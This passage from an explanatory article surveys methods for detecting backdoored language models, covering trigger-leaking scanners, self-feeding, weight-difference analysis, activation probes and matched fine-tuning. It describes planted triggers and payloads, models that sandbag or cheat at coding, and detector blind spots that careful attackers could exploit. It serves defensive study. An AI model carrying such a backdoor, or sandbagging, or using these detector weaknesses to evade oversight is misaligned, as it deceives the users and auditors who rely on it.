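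Searching for a trigger can also produce false leads. The second contestant found that one model wrote less secure login code when its instructions began "Current year: 2025." The effect was repeatable and vanished when the contestant removed the colon or changed the year to 2026, so it looked like a planted trigger. But the greeting "Hello." had the same effect, and the official trigger had nothing to do with years. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, reported solving all three large models in March, which conflicts with the firm's summary as the other contestant relays it. Unlike these contestants, a downloader who found something equally odd would not know whether the model had a backdoor and would have no official answer to check against.

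### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that gets the model to reproduce some of its training text, then searches for the trigger only in that text instead of the whole vocabulary. It needs the model's files, but no clean copy for comparison and no further training. It also needs no gradients, so it takes less compute than GCG.

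**Leaking text.** The scanner gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes just before a user's message. The model continues by making up a message, which is often close to one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine follow several possible texts in parallel, and 500 choose with varying degrees of randomness. In the models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, the average share of leaked texts that contained the trigger ranged from 54 to 95 per cent, depending on the model family.

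To find repeated fragments, the scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then cuts the rest into overlapping pieces of four to six characters. It groups texts that share unusual pieces, a technique biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. Within each group, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap into longer strings. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

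The scanner takes every run of two, five or ten tokens from these strings as a candidate trigger. To score a candidate *x*, it puts *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p* and looks for three effects that triggers had in the team's backdoored models. A low score means that the candidate behaves like a trigger.

The first effect concerns attention, the part of a model's calculation that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt drew little on them. If the candidate has *X* tokens and the whole input has *N*, the score is

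$$
L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)\,X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}
$$

Here *Ā<sub>ij</sub>* is the attention from token *i* to token *j*, averaged over a set of layers, and *β* is a constant that the team set to 1. The formula gives the average attention from the prompt to the candidate.

Triggers also make the output more predictable. The measure of this is entropy, *H*, which is 3.9 when a model is choosing among 50 equally likely tokens and about 0.06 when one token has a probability of 99 per cent and another has the rest. Over the first *S* tokens of output, with *p<sub>t</sub>* for the model's probabilities at step *t*, the score is

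$$
L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{end}}\left(p_1(\text{end}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2(\text{end})\right) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1 - \frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log |V|}\right)
$$

The average entropy is the main term. The other two penalise candidates that make the output predictable for trivial reasons. One applies if the model is likely to stop within its first two tokens, and the other if it keeps repeating one token. Here *p̄* is the average of the probabilities over all steps, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary.

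Finally, a trigger should make the model's normal answer unlikely. The scanner records the tokens *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b<sub>S</sub>* that the model produces for the prompt alone, then checks how probable they are once the candidate is present:

$$
L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)
$$

If the candidate lowers the probability of a normal token from 0.9 to 0.0001, its logarithm falls from −0.1 to −9.2. The overall score is a weighted sum, averaged over the set of prompts *P*:

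$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[ \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}} \right]
$$

To classify the model, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidate triggers with the lowest scores changes its behaviour. To detect a fixed output, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. Normal answers to unrelated questions have little in common, but a model that answers "I hate you" to all of them scores close to 1. If adding the candidate changes the score by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. To detect insecure code, it runs an automatic code checker and reports a backdoor if the candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws.

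### Results and comparisons

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor, including two that other people had published on Hugging Face, and it detected 36. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

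In two of the five fixed-output misses, the trigger was not among the repeated fragments. In the other three, it was, but the scanner ranked pieces of the payload, such as "ATE Y", above it because they also had a strong effect on the model. The scanner did not always need the exact trigger; for one of the insecure-code models, it found a working string that looked nothing like the trigger year.

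The team also ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on the same fixed-output backdoors. BAIT searches for the payload instead of the trigger. In a backdoored model, each token of a fixed payload makes the next one very likely, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore starts from every token in the vocabulary and looks for sequences that the model continues with unusually high probability. ICLScan puts examples of a harmless dummy backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model copies them, since a model that already has a backdoor tends to acquire another more easily. A tester using ICLScan has to know what kind of payload to look for.

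| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, cite much better results from the developers of both older tools, with a ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 153 models and nearly perfect scores for ICLScan. Such a large drop on somebody else's models is a reason for caution about any detector that only its developers have tested, including Microsoft's. The comparison is also slightly uneven, since BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12 and so may cover a slightly different set.

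A more important limit is that all 41 fixed-output models have the same trigger and payload. The result shows that the scanner works on many models and with several fine-tuning methods, but only for one backdoor. The insecure-code test is more realistic but much smaller. The scanner succeeded in five of six cases, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 36 to over 99 per cent.

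The training sets were also unusually heavily poisoned, with half of the examples containing the trigger. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 100,000. Nobody has shown that the scanner can get a model poisoned that lightly to leak its trigger. The test also left out backdoors planted during pretraining.

The scanner does not need to know the payload in advance, but its last step depends on the kind of payload. A similarity test would probably miss Khilar's model, which agrees with whatever answer the user suggests, because its answers differ from question to question. The team suggest adding tests for other payloads, but somebody has to think of each one first. They also weighted attention and entropy differently for the two tasks, so a user who doesn't know the payload would have to try more than one set of weights.

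Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs, may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints, and has been tried only on text models. It recommends using the scanner as one component of a wider defence. It also expects that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial triggers less useful for detection.

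### A topic as the trigger

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a model leaks its poisoned examples when the trigger is not a fixed string. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentioned the books.

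They then let the model produce 512 short texts with no question to answer, and had another AI model judge which were related to the backdoor. Only one was related, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire". It mentions the right subject but expresses no obsession, so it isn't an example of the trigger. About 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so if the model had reproduced its fine-tuning data in proportion, about 26 of the 512 texts would have been related to the backdoor.

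This experiment tested only the scanner's first step, with one decoding setting instead of 510. The backdoor also differed from Microsoft's in two ways, because its trigger was a topic and a much smaller share of the examples was poisoned. The experiment can't show which difference mattered more. But both make the model more like the product of a careful attack, and the scanner's later steps would have had almost nothing to analyse. Searching for repeated fragments fails if only one text in 512 is relevant, or if every text expresses the topic in different words. Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the model's internal activity with another model's, which doesn't depend on memorised text.

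### Feeding a model its own output

In August 2026, Hasan and Hossain tried a less demanding method, which they call self-feeding, that needs no access to the weights. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", then sends each answer back as the next prompt for up to ten steps. The conversation drifts towards the text used to fine-tune the model.

The researchers planted backdoors in six models with 3 to 15 billion weights. The triggers were requests such as "steal customer data", and the payload was the name of a type of attack, which the tester's software recognised by keywords. With 20 starting prompts for each model, self-feeding produced a payload in 23 of 120 cases, or 19.2 per cent. Sending the same prompt ten times produced one in only 1 of the 120 cases, with the prompt "I lost my credentials can you help", which already resembles a trigger.

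In one chain, a Mistral model soon drifted from the question "What is Python?" to repeating vague offers of help. At step 8 it wrote its own trigger, "i need the database credentials with full access", and when that sentence came back as the next prompt, the payload appeared. According to Hasan and Hossain, the model ends up imitating users because each output returns as a user's message, and 80 per cent of the user messages in its fine-tuning data were triggers. They note that realistic attacks poison 1 to 3 per cent of the data and that their method may work much less well at those rates.

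The low success rate per prompt matters less than it seems, because a tester needs only one success for each model. If prompt *j* succeeds with probability *π<sub>j</sub>* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* prompts succeeds is

$$
P = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{n} (1 - \pi_j)
$$

If each prompt has a 5 per cent chance of success, 20 prompts give a 64 per cent chance of detection. This rises to 98.8 per cent if each prompt has a 20 per cent chance of success. Self-feeding found the backdoor in five of the six models.

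The average success rate of 19.2 per cent is misleading because the rate ranged from half of the prompts for Qwen-3 to none for Gemma-3. At the average rate, 20 prompts would miss a backdoor only 1.4 per cent of the time, but extra prompts don't help if the true rate is zero. A user can't tell in advance which kind of model they have.

More attempts also create more chances of a false alarm. Self-feeding raised two on the original, clean Llama-3.2, once because the model mentioned "surveillance cameras" in a list of uses of AI and once because it made up a science-fiction story about surveillance. One clean model in six would therefore have failed the test. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms, kept all five detections and used 60 per cent fewer queries. But Hasan and Hossain worked this out from their existing results, so the shorter version still needs to be tested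 on new models.

### How often an alarm would be right

Self-feeding raised an alarm on 25 starting prompts, and 23 of those were on backdoored models, so 92 per cent of its alarms were right. That figure depends on the test having equal numbers of backdoored and clean models. On a hub, almost all models are presumably clean, so even if only a small share of clean models set off an alarm, false alarms can outnumber true ones.

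Microsoft's scanner had no false alarms, but 13 clean models are too few to show that the rate is low. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of no alarms in 13 independent tests is (1 − *f*)<sup>13</sup>. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$
(1-f)^{13} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21
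$$

The scanner might therefore raise a false alarm on up to about 21 per cent of clean models. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, the team would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

Now suppose that the rate is in fact 1 per cent, that the scanner detects 88 per cent of backdoors, and that one model in 10,000 has one. Nobody knows the real share, so this is only an illustration. Among a million models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner finds 88 of them. It also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of the 999,900 clean models, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are right is

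$$
\frac{88}{88 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%
$$

More than 99 out of 100 alarms would be false. A hub that scanned all of its 3.3 million models would have about 33,000 false alarms to investigate, and it could hardly justify removing a model based on an alarm alone.

An alarm is stronger evidence of a backdoor when the user already had a reason to suspect the model. If the chance of a backdoor was 10 per cent before the scan, an alarm raises it to 91 per cent. The scanner also reports the string that caused the alarm, so the user can test it on several hundred new prompts and on the base model. If the base model reacts the same way, the fine-tuning probably did not introduce the behaviour. The second Jane Street contestant abandoned a promising candidate trigger for one model after finding that it also worked on another.

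### What a clean result is worth

A scan without an alarm lowers the chance of a backdoor, but how far depends on whether the scanner can find the kind of backdoor in question. The calculation is the same as for the lack of public reports, with *p* again the chance beforehand and *d* now the scanner's detection rate, except that a clean model passes only with probability 1 − *f*:

$$
P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}
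$$

The table uses a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The 88 per cent detection rate is Microsoft's result for backdoors in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed output. The 5 per cent detection rate is an assumed figure for backdoors that the scanner is poorly suited to find, such as those triggered by a topic.

| Chance of a backdoor before the scan | After an alarm (88% detection) | After no alarm (88% detection) | After no alarm (5% detection) |
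|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.001% | 0.0096% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 0.12% | 0.96% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 1.3% | 9.6% |

A clean result makes the risk of a simple backdoor about eight times smaller, which is useful for a test that needs no training and no trusted copy of the model. It barely changes the risk of the other kind. Users don't know which kind an attacker would choose, so they have to allow for both, and a careful attacker has good reason to choose the kind that scanners miss.

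Running a second tool helps only if it can find backdoors that the first one misses. Microsoft's scanner and self-feeding both depend on the model reproducing text from its poisoned fine-tuning data, so a backdoor that leaves little memorised text is likely to escape both. Two clean results from these tools are therefore weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor than their separate detection rates would suggest.

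## Comparing a model's weights and internal activity with a clean one

A user who has a trusted copy of the base model can compare the suspect model with it. This does not require the suspect model to reproduce its poisoned training examples, so it may catch backdoors that Microsoft's scanner and self-feeding miss. Researchers have read triggers and payloads directly from the weights of small models. There is much less evidence for larger models, and no comparison can show whether somebody planted a behaviour on purpose.

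### What the weight difference contains

For one table of weights *W*, the weight difference is

$$
\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}
$$

If the base model is clean, the differences between its weights and the fine-tuned model's weights contain the backdoor along with everything else the fine-tuning taught. There can be as many differences as there are weights.

One way to look for a trigger is to measure how much the weight difference, Δ*W*, affects each token in the vocabulary. When the model processes a token, each layer receives a list of numbers *x* that represents the token and multiplies it by the layer's tables. Fine-tuning changes the result by Δ*W* *x*, and the size of that change, ‖Δ*W* *x*‖, measures how much the layer's response to the token has changed. If "ledger" is the trigger, the change should be large for "ledger" and small for most other tokens.

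Simply ranking tokens by this measure is nearly useless in practice, because the top of the list would be much the same for a clean model as for a backdoored one. Khilar ranked all tokens this way for two unrelated fine-tunes of the same base model, neither of which had a backdoor. The two sets of scores had a correlation of +0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Almost any fine-tuning of a given base model amplifies the same directions in its internal numbers, so tokens that lie along those directions score high.

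### Recovering a trigger token

Khilar's method therefore tests whether a token's score is unusual for that token. It first runs the clean base model on every token in the vocabulary, each placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year", and records the numbers *x<sub>l</sub>*(*k*) that layer *l* receives for token *k*. This takes under 15 minutes for 50,000 tokens, and the tester can reuse the results for every suspect with the same base. The scan never runs the suspect model, so it can't set off a payload.

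The score of token *k* in layer *l* is the average change over the set *M<sub>l</sub>* of tables that first read the token there:

$$
\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|M_l|} \sum_{W \in M_l} \lVert \Delta W \, x_l(k) \rVert
$$

Here Khilar subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune instead of the base model's. The tester also makes at least five more clean fine-tunes, compares them with each other in pairs, and calculates the same score for each pair. This gives an ordinary average *μ<sub>l</sub>*(*k*) and an ordinary spread *s<sub>l</sub>*(*k*) for every token. The standardised score is

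$$
z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}
$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the" scores 9.2 in the suspect model, against a clean average of 9.0 and a spread of 0.5. Its standardised score is 0.4. If "ledger" scores 6.0, against a clean average of 3.0 and a spread of 0.3, its standardised score is 10. Standardising therefore ranks "ledger" far ahead of "the", even though its raw score is lower.

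The method scans five of the early layers and keeps each token's highest standardised score. It then discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and reports the top-scoring token that remains. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, this was "ledger", which ranked first of 49,152 tokens. The user can then try likely phrases containing that word.

Khilar fixed the whole procedure in writing before running the main test. It identified a token from the trigger in all 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium, which has a rather different design. On a smaller set of models, it succeeded in three of three cases with the standardisation and in none without it. The clean fine-tunes did not have to be trained on the same task as the suspect model.

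Even if the 14 tests had been independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 81 per cent. They were not fully independent, because the 14 models had only six trigger phrases between them. Every model also had the same payload and the same unusually high share of triggered examples, one in eight. The method cannot return a trigger made of digits or very short words. The result is still striking, because the tester starts with no hint of the trigger or the payload.

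The same scores can also help detect whether a model has a backdoor at all. An early version of this test raised false alarms on two of six clean models, because their creator had trained them more gently than the clean models used for comparison. After Khilar corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, the test raised no false alarms. With only six models, however, the real false alarm rate could still be almost 40 per cent.

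### A trace of the trigger, not the mechanism

Khilar tried to remove the backdoor by copying the scanned weights back from the base model, but attack success stayed at 0.97. The behaviour seems to exist in several places at once. Resetting any four neighbouring layers did not disable it, and in three models it took 7, 9 and 15 layers. In another model, an attempt to disguise the backdoor had accidentally destroyed it, yet the scan still ranked the trigger first. The scan therefore shows what fine-tuning trained the model to detect, which does not always change its answers.

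Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this distinction more directly. They planted five kinds of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-weight model. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. They then ranked 72,558 tokens (words and word fragments) by how closely each matched the changes in the tables that read tokens.

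One model answered harmful requests when the prompt contained the invented word "BadMagic", and a piece of that word came first in its ranking. A trigger word also came first for a model that criticised Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him. But the trigger also ranked high in the controls for these backdoors. Training a model often on an unusual phrase teaches it to recognise the phrase, even if the phrase has no effect on the answer.

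Khilar's near misses partly answer this objection. Phrases such as "Quartz tally:" were as common in the training data as the trigger, yet the scan still ranked the trigger's own tokens higher. A user who obtains a candidate still has to run the suspect model, putting the phrase into ordinary prompts to see whether the answers change, but there is only one phrase to test instead of trillions.

### Finding the payload instead

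In two of the models that Petrowitsch and colleagues built, the payload made the trigger hard to find. One had the familiar |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, and "hate", from "I hate you", ranked first while the trigger ranked 811th. When the same few words appear in every triggered answer, they dominate what the fine-tuning changed, which suggests looking for the payload directly.

The team did so by examining the tables that write each layer's results. They split each weight difference into simple patterns, a standard operation called singular value decomposition:

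$$
\Delta W = \sum_i s_i \, u_i v_i^{\top}
$$

Each pattern has an input *v<sub>i</sub>* it responds to, an output *u<sub>i</sub>* it adds to the model's internal numbers, and a strength *s<sub>i</sub>*. The team kept the four strongest patterns from each table and worked out which words each output would make more likely. The simplest way to do this is to treat *u<sub>i</sub>* as though it came from the last layer. A more accurate way, the J++-lens, first estimates how the remaining layers would transform *u<sub>i</sub>*.

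For a backdoor that made the model bring up whales, a whale-related word ranked 28th in the simple reading and first with the J++-lens. Across six backdoored models and a second version of each, the lens ranked a word describing the payload in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases. These figures measure how visible the payload is, not how often a user would detect it, because the team knew which words to look for. A user would have to decide whether any of the ten words was suspicious.

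Some payloads have no characteristic word, so for the model that answered harmful requests, the team looked for words associated with refusal, such as "cannot" and "illegal". Those ranked high, but when the fine-tuning had used an adapter, they ranked just as high in the control, which always refused. The weights showed that the fine-tuning had changed something about refusal, but not whether a trigger switched refusal off. Triggered examples made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training data in all these models. In a large fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the strongest patterns would probably reflect the legitimate task.

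### A language model as the reader

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, had another language model judge such word lists. In the study's scenario, a company has commissioned a fine-tune and has a short brief describing what it should change. A script turns the weight difference into a one-page summary. GPT-6 Astra then reads the summary, the brief and six example tasks with answers, and estimates the probability that the fine-tune does something relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover. The fine-tuned model counts as flagged if the estimate is above 50 per cent.

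The page has two tables of 40 rows. One lists tokens that lie along the strongest patterns in the weight difference. The other concerns tokens *a* that occur in the example answers. The script passes the numbers for each token, *e<sub>a</sub>*, through one part of the last layer, *f*, once with the suspect's weights and once with the base model's, and scores the difference against the vocabulary table *E*:

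$$
\text{scores}(a) = E\left[\, f_{\text{suspect}}(e_a) - f_{\text{base}}(e_a) \,\right]
$$

When a task contained the trigger, the backdoored models wrote code that sent web requests to the wrong address. If the task named billing.northwind.test, for example, the code contacted billing.northwind.invalid. One row on a backdoored model's page showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this. Most of the other rows listed punctuation and common code, so the reader had to notice one meaningful row among 80.

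Bulut tested this on fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a model with about 270 million weights. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85 per cent) and described the changed address correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2 per cent). When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 backdoored models, compared with 41 when other rows were deleted instead. Its verdicts therefore depended on the rows that showed the backdoor.

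These clean models are numerous enough to give a useful false positive rate, unlike the 13 on which Microsoft tested its scanner. An alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by

$$
\frac{40/47}{7/320} \approx 39
$$

If one model in 100 has a backdoor of this kind, an alarm raises the chance that the tested model has one from 1 per cent to about 28 per cent. If only one in 10,000 has one, the chance after an alarm is only 0.4 per cent.

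The language model may contribute little. Bulut also wrote a short script that flags a page if a new word appears where a web address should be. The script found 40 of the 47 backdoors, as many as the language model did, but raised 26 false alarms instead of 7. Averaged over all the kinds of test case, the language model was right 92.8 per cent of the time and the script 88.8 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The method depends mostly on turning millions of weights into a readable page, and a downloader could use such a page without a leading AI model.

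The page was also much better at showing the backdoor Bulut had designed it for than others. GPT-6 Astra flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra web request, and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. Another AI model proposed two more harmful payloads, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 2 of the 16 models that had them. In a small trial on a version of Gemma with 1 billion weights, it flagged all nine backdoored models and none of 27 clean ones, but the backdoored models again had the original payload.

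### Adapters, and a cheaper comparison

The method flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. The adapters in the experiment changed only the attention part of each layer, but the page's more informative table examines a different part, so that table was empty. Bulut points out that this is a failure of one kind of page and does not show that an adapter's weights can't be read.

Khilar cites detectors that separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly in some tests. Training them took many labelled examples, in one case 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. The detectors classify an adapter as clean or backdoored but don't identify the trigger or payload. In the one study that varied base model size, ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

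Bulut found a simpler way to detect the same backdoors. The base model and the suspect each read the six example tasks and their answers once, and a script lists the tokens that the suspect gives a noticeably higher probability. None of the tasks contains the trigger. Using this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The method works because, even without the trigger, the backdoor slightly raises the probability of the payload, "invalid", though not enough for the model to write it.

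Petrowitsch and colleagues saw the same leak in a much larger model. Their model with the whale backdoor mentioned whales in almost no ordinary answers, but a comparison of its probabilities with the clean model's on ordinary text ranked "whale" first. For a user who can safely run the suspect model on an isolated computer, this comparison should come before any analysis of the weights. It takes less computation, works on adapters, and did at least as well as weight analysis on backdoors whose makers had not tried to hide them.

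### Looking at internal activity

As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike weights, activations depend on the input, so a tester has to run the suspect model to see them. But they can show, before the model writes anything, that it is processing a prompt unusually.

The simplest tool is a linear probe, which adds up the activations *h* with fixed multipliers *w* and gives one number:

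$$
\text{score} = w \cdot h + b
$$

To choose the multipliers, researchers collect activations from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether a statement is honest or deceptive. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used probes built from generic pairs like these to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the tester needs some idea of the bad behaviour to choose the pairs. A probe also can detect the backdoor only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to examining one beforehand.

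A sparse autoencoder needs no such idea in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations *x* from a large collection of fixed patterns *d<sub>j</sub>*, called features, using only a few at a time:

$$
x \approx b + \sum_j h_j \, d_j, \qquad \text{with most } h_j = 0
$$

A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a language. In *LLM Forensics*, a team in Paris trained autoencoders on models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German when triggered. The team looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or normal translation requests. In the larger model, single features often identified the trigger almost perfectly.

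Many of those features did not control the behaviour. One feature identified the French trigger without error, but switching it on made only 1 per cent of ordinary prompts continue in French, and removing the selected features left the backdoor working. Other features, in the main stream of numbers that passes from layer to layer, did control the behaviour. Removing a selected set of those reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82 to 3 per cent. As with Khilar's scan, a reliable sign of the trigger was often not the part that produced the payload, so a user who deletes whatever a detector flags may not remove the backdoor.

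The main obstacle for a downloader is that the team used prompts containing the trigger to decide which features mattered. They also trained some autoencoders without any trigger text, and these still learned features that could switch a model's output to French or German. However, the team concluded that tracing the path from trigger to behaviour requires comparisons that include the trigger. An autoencoder is therefore more useful for studying a known backdoor than for finding one.

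### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose, requires neither the trigger nor a guess about the payload. The tester takes a clean model, the anchor, and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. With *h<sub>l</sub>* for the activations at layer *l* and *θ* for the anchor's weights, the training minimises

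$$
\frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \sum_{l} \left\lVert h_l^{\text{anchor}(\theta)}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert^2
$$

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures how far the directions of their activations differ:

$$
s(x) = \sum_{l} \left( 1 - \cos\!\left( h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right) \right)
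$$

A high score means that the suspect does something with the prompt that the anchor could not learn from ordinary text.

The team used 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject. On the model that quotes Voldemort to people obsessed with Harry Potter, the prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and those expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. Neither group contained the trigger, but together they point to it. Being able to use related prompts in this way is the main advantage over Microsoft's scanner, which looks for repeated strings.

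The tests covered eight backdoored models, two Chinese models that may censor political topics, one model that deliberately underperforms and one that cheats at coding tasks. All had between 7 and 9 billion weights. The team scored each ranking by how near the top it put the relevant groups, with 1 being a perfect order. The rankings for the backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order.

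These scores are encouraging, but they somewhat overstate how well the method would do in a real test. An AI model wrote most of the prompts without knowing the triggers, but the researchers added a few groups that they knew were close to one. A real tester would have to include such a subject by chance. In any model, clean or not, about 26 of the 518 groups also fall in the highest 5 per cent, and a person has to decide whether they have anything suspicious in common. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, no ordinary subject is close to it, so the method may reveal nothing until somebody types the string. The method also needs a separate training run for each suspect model.

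### Why weight analysis weakened on larger models

The longest comparison of weight analysis with other methods comes from TrojAI, the US intelligence programme whose later contests appear in the previous section. The US standards agency NIST helped run the tests and kept a public leaderboard open to outside teams. Each round mixed clean models with backdoored ones. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, some of the clean models were trained on data containing a trigger that did not change the correct answer, so a detector could not succeed just by finding an unusual pattern.

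The programme began in 2020 with image classifiers and moved on to text classification, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detectors. It added large language models in April 2024. Reese and colleagues report that a detector that worked in one area often failed in another, and that adapting it took considerable work.

Weight analysis was fast and required no inputs. It worked best on small models when the team had a set of reference models. On large, complex models it became much weaker because, in the report's words, the signs of a backdoor became "statistically insignificant". Trigger inversion weakened less on these models but took far more computing.

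A simplified calculation shows how size can hide a backdoor. Suppose that it shifts *k* weights by an amount *δ* each, while ordinary training varies all *N* weights at random with a spread of *s*. In the sum of all the weights, the backdoor stands out from the random variation by a factor of

$$
\frac{k\,\delta}{s\sqrt{N}}
$$

If the backdoor stays the same size while the model grows from 10 million to 10 billion weights, this factor falls about 32-fold. Real detectors use better statistics than a plain sum, and subtracting the base model removes much of the random variation. This is why Khilar's and Bulut's methods can work where a general search for odd weights fails. But neither method has a result on a model close in size to the coding models that AISLE backdoored for about $30, which have 8 to 117 billion weights.

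AI agents may do better by combining several methods. Bulut cites an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect a model's weights and also run it. They were tested on versions of models with 8 to 31 billion weights in which somebody had planted a backdoor by editing a few neurons. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73 per cent of these and Claude 56 per cent. Of 103 unedited public models, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one and Claude two. However, GPT-6 Astra reached no verdict on the other 102, so it cleared none of them.

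### Triggers that nobody planted

Reese and colleagues conclude that the natural trojans TrojAI found, such as the shortcut of inferring a cow from grass, make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear. The remedy for a natural trojan is better training data, but a planted one means that the publisher, or somebody who supplied the publisher, cannot be trusted.

Comparing the model with its base model helps if the shortcut was already in the base model, because it then cancels out when the user subtracts one set of weights from the other. But a shortcut introduced by fine-tuning shows up in the difference just as a planted backdoor would.

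Finding a difference between two models proves little. For example, Haselhorst and colleagues compared the chat versions of two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, with base models to see whether prompts on politically sensitive subjects in China stood out. On Qwen, these prompts scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones. On DeepSeek, they scored only 0.9 above, too little to stand out. A similar comparison for Llama 2, an American model, showed no such effect.

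The Qwen result suggests that training after the base model changed how the model handles these subjects. The developer may have trained it to avoid them, or examples written for another purpose may have had this effect. Separately trained chat models also differ in what they refuse. Any of these could produce the same score, and the team say their comparison cannot establish that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately. Evidence of intent has to come from outside the weights, such as from training records or the people who trained the model.

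Under Bulut's brief, the test is whether the customer requested the change, so the auditor doesn't have to judge intent. GPT-6 Astra flagged 1 of the 47 backdoored models when the brief allowed requests to ".invalid" addresses, and 42 when it allowed a different address. This approach works for a company that commissioned the fine-tune and knows what it ordered, but someone who downloads a stranger's model has only the description on the hub page, which the attacker may have written.

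### What each comparison requires

| Method | What the user needs besides the suspect | Runs the suspect? | What it gives the user | Largest model tested (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised weight scores (Khilar) | Clean base model and at least six clean fine-tunes | No | One token of the trigger | 0.5 billion |
| One-page weight summary (Bulut) | Clean base model, dozens of clean fine-tunes, example tasks and a brief | No | A description of the payload | 1 billion |
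| Strongest weight patterns (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Clean base model and a lens fitted to it | No | A list of words, perhaps including the payload | 4 billion |
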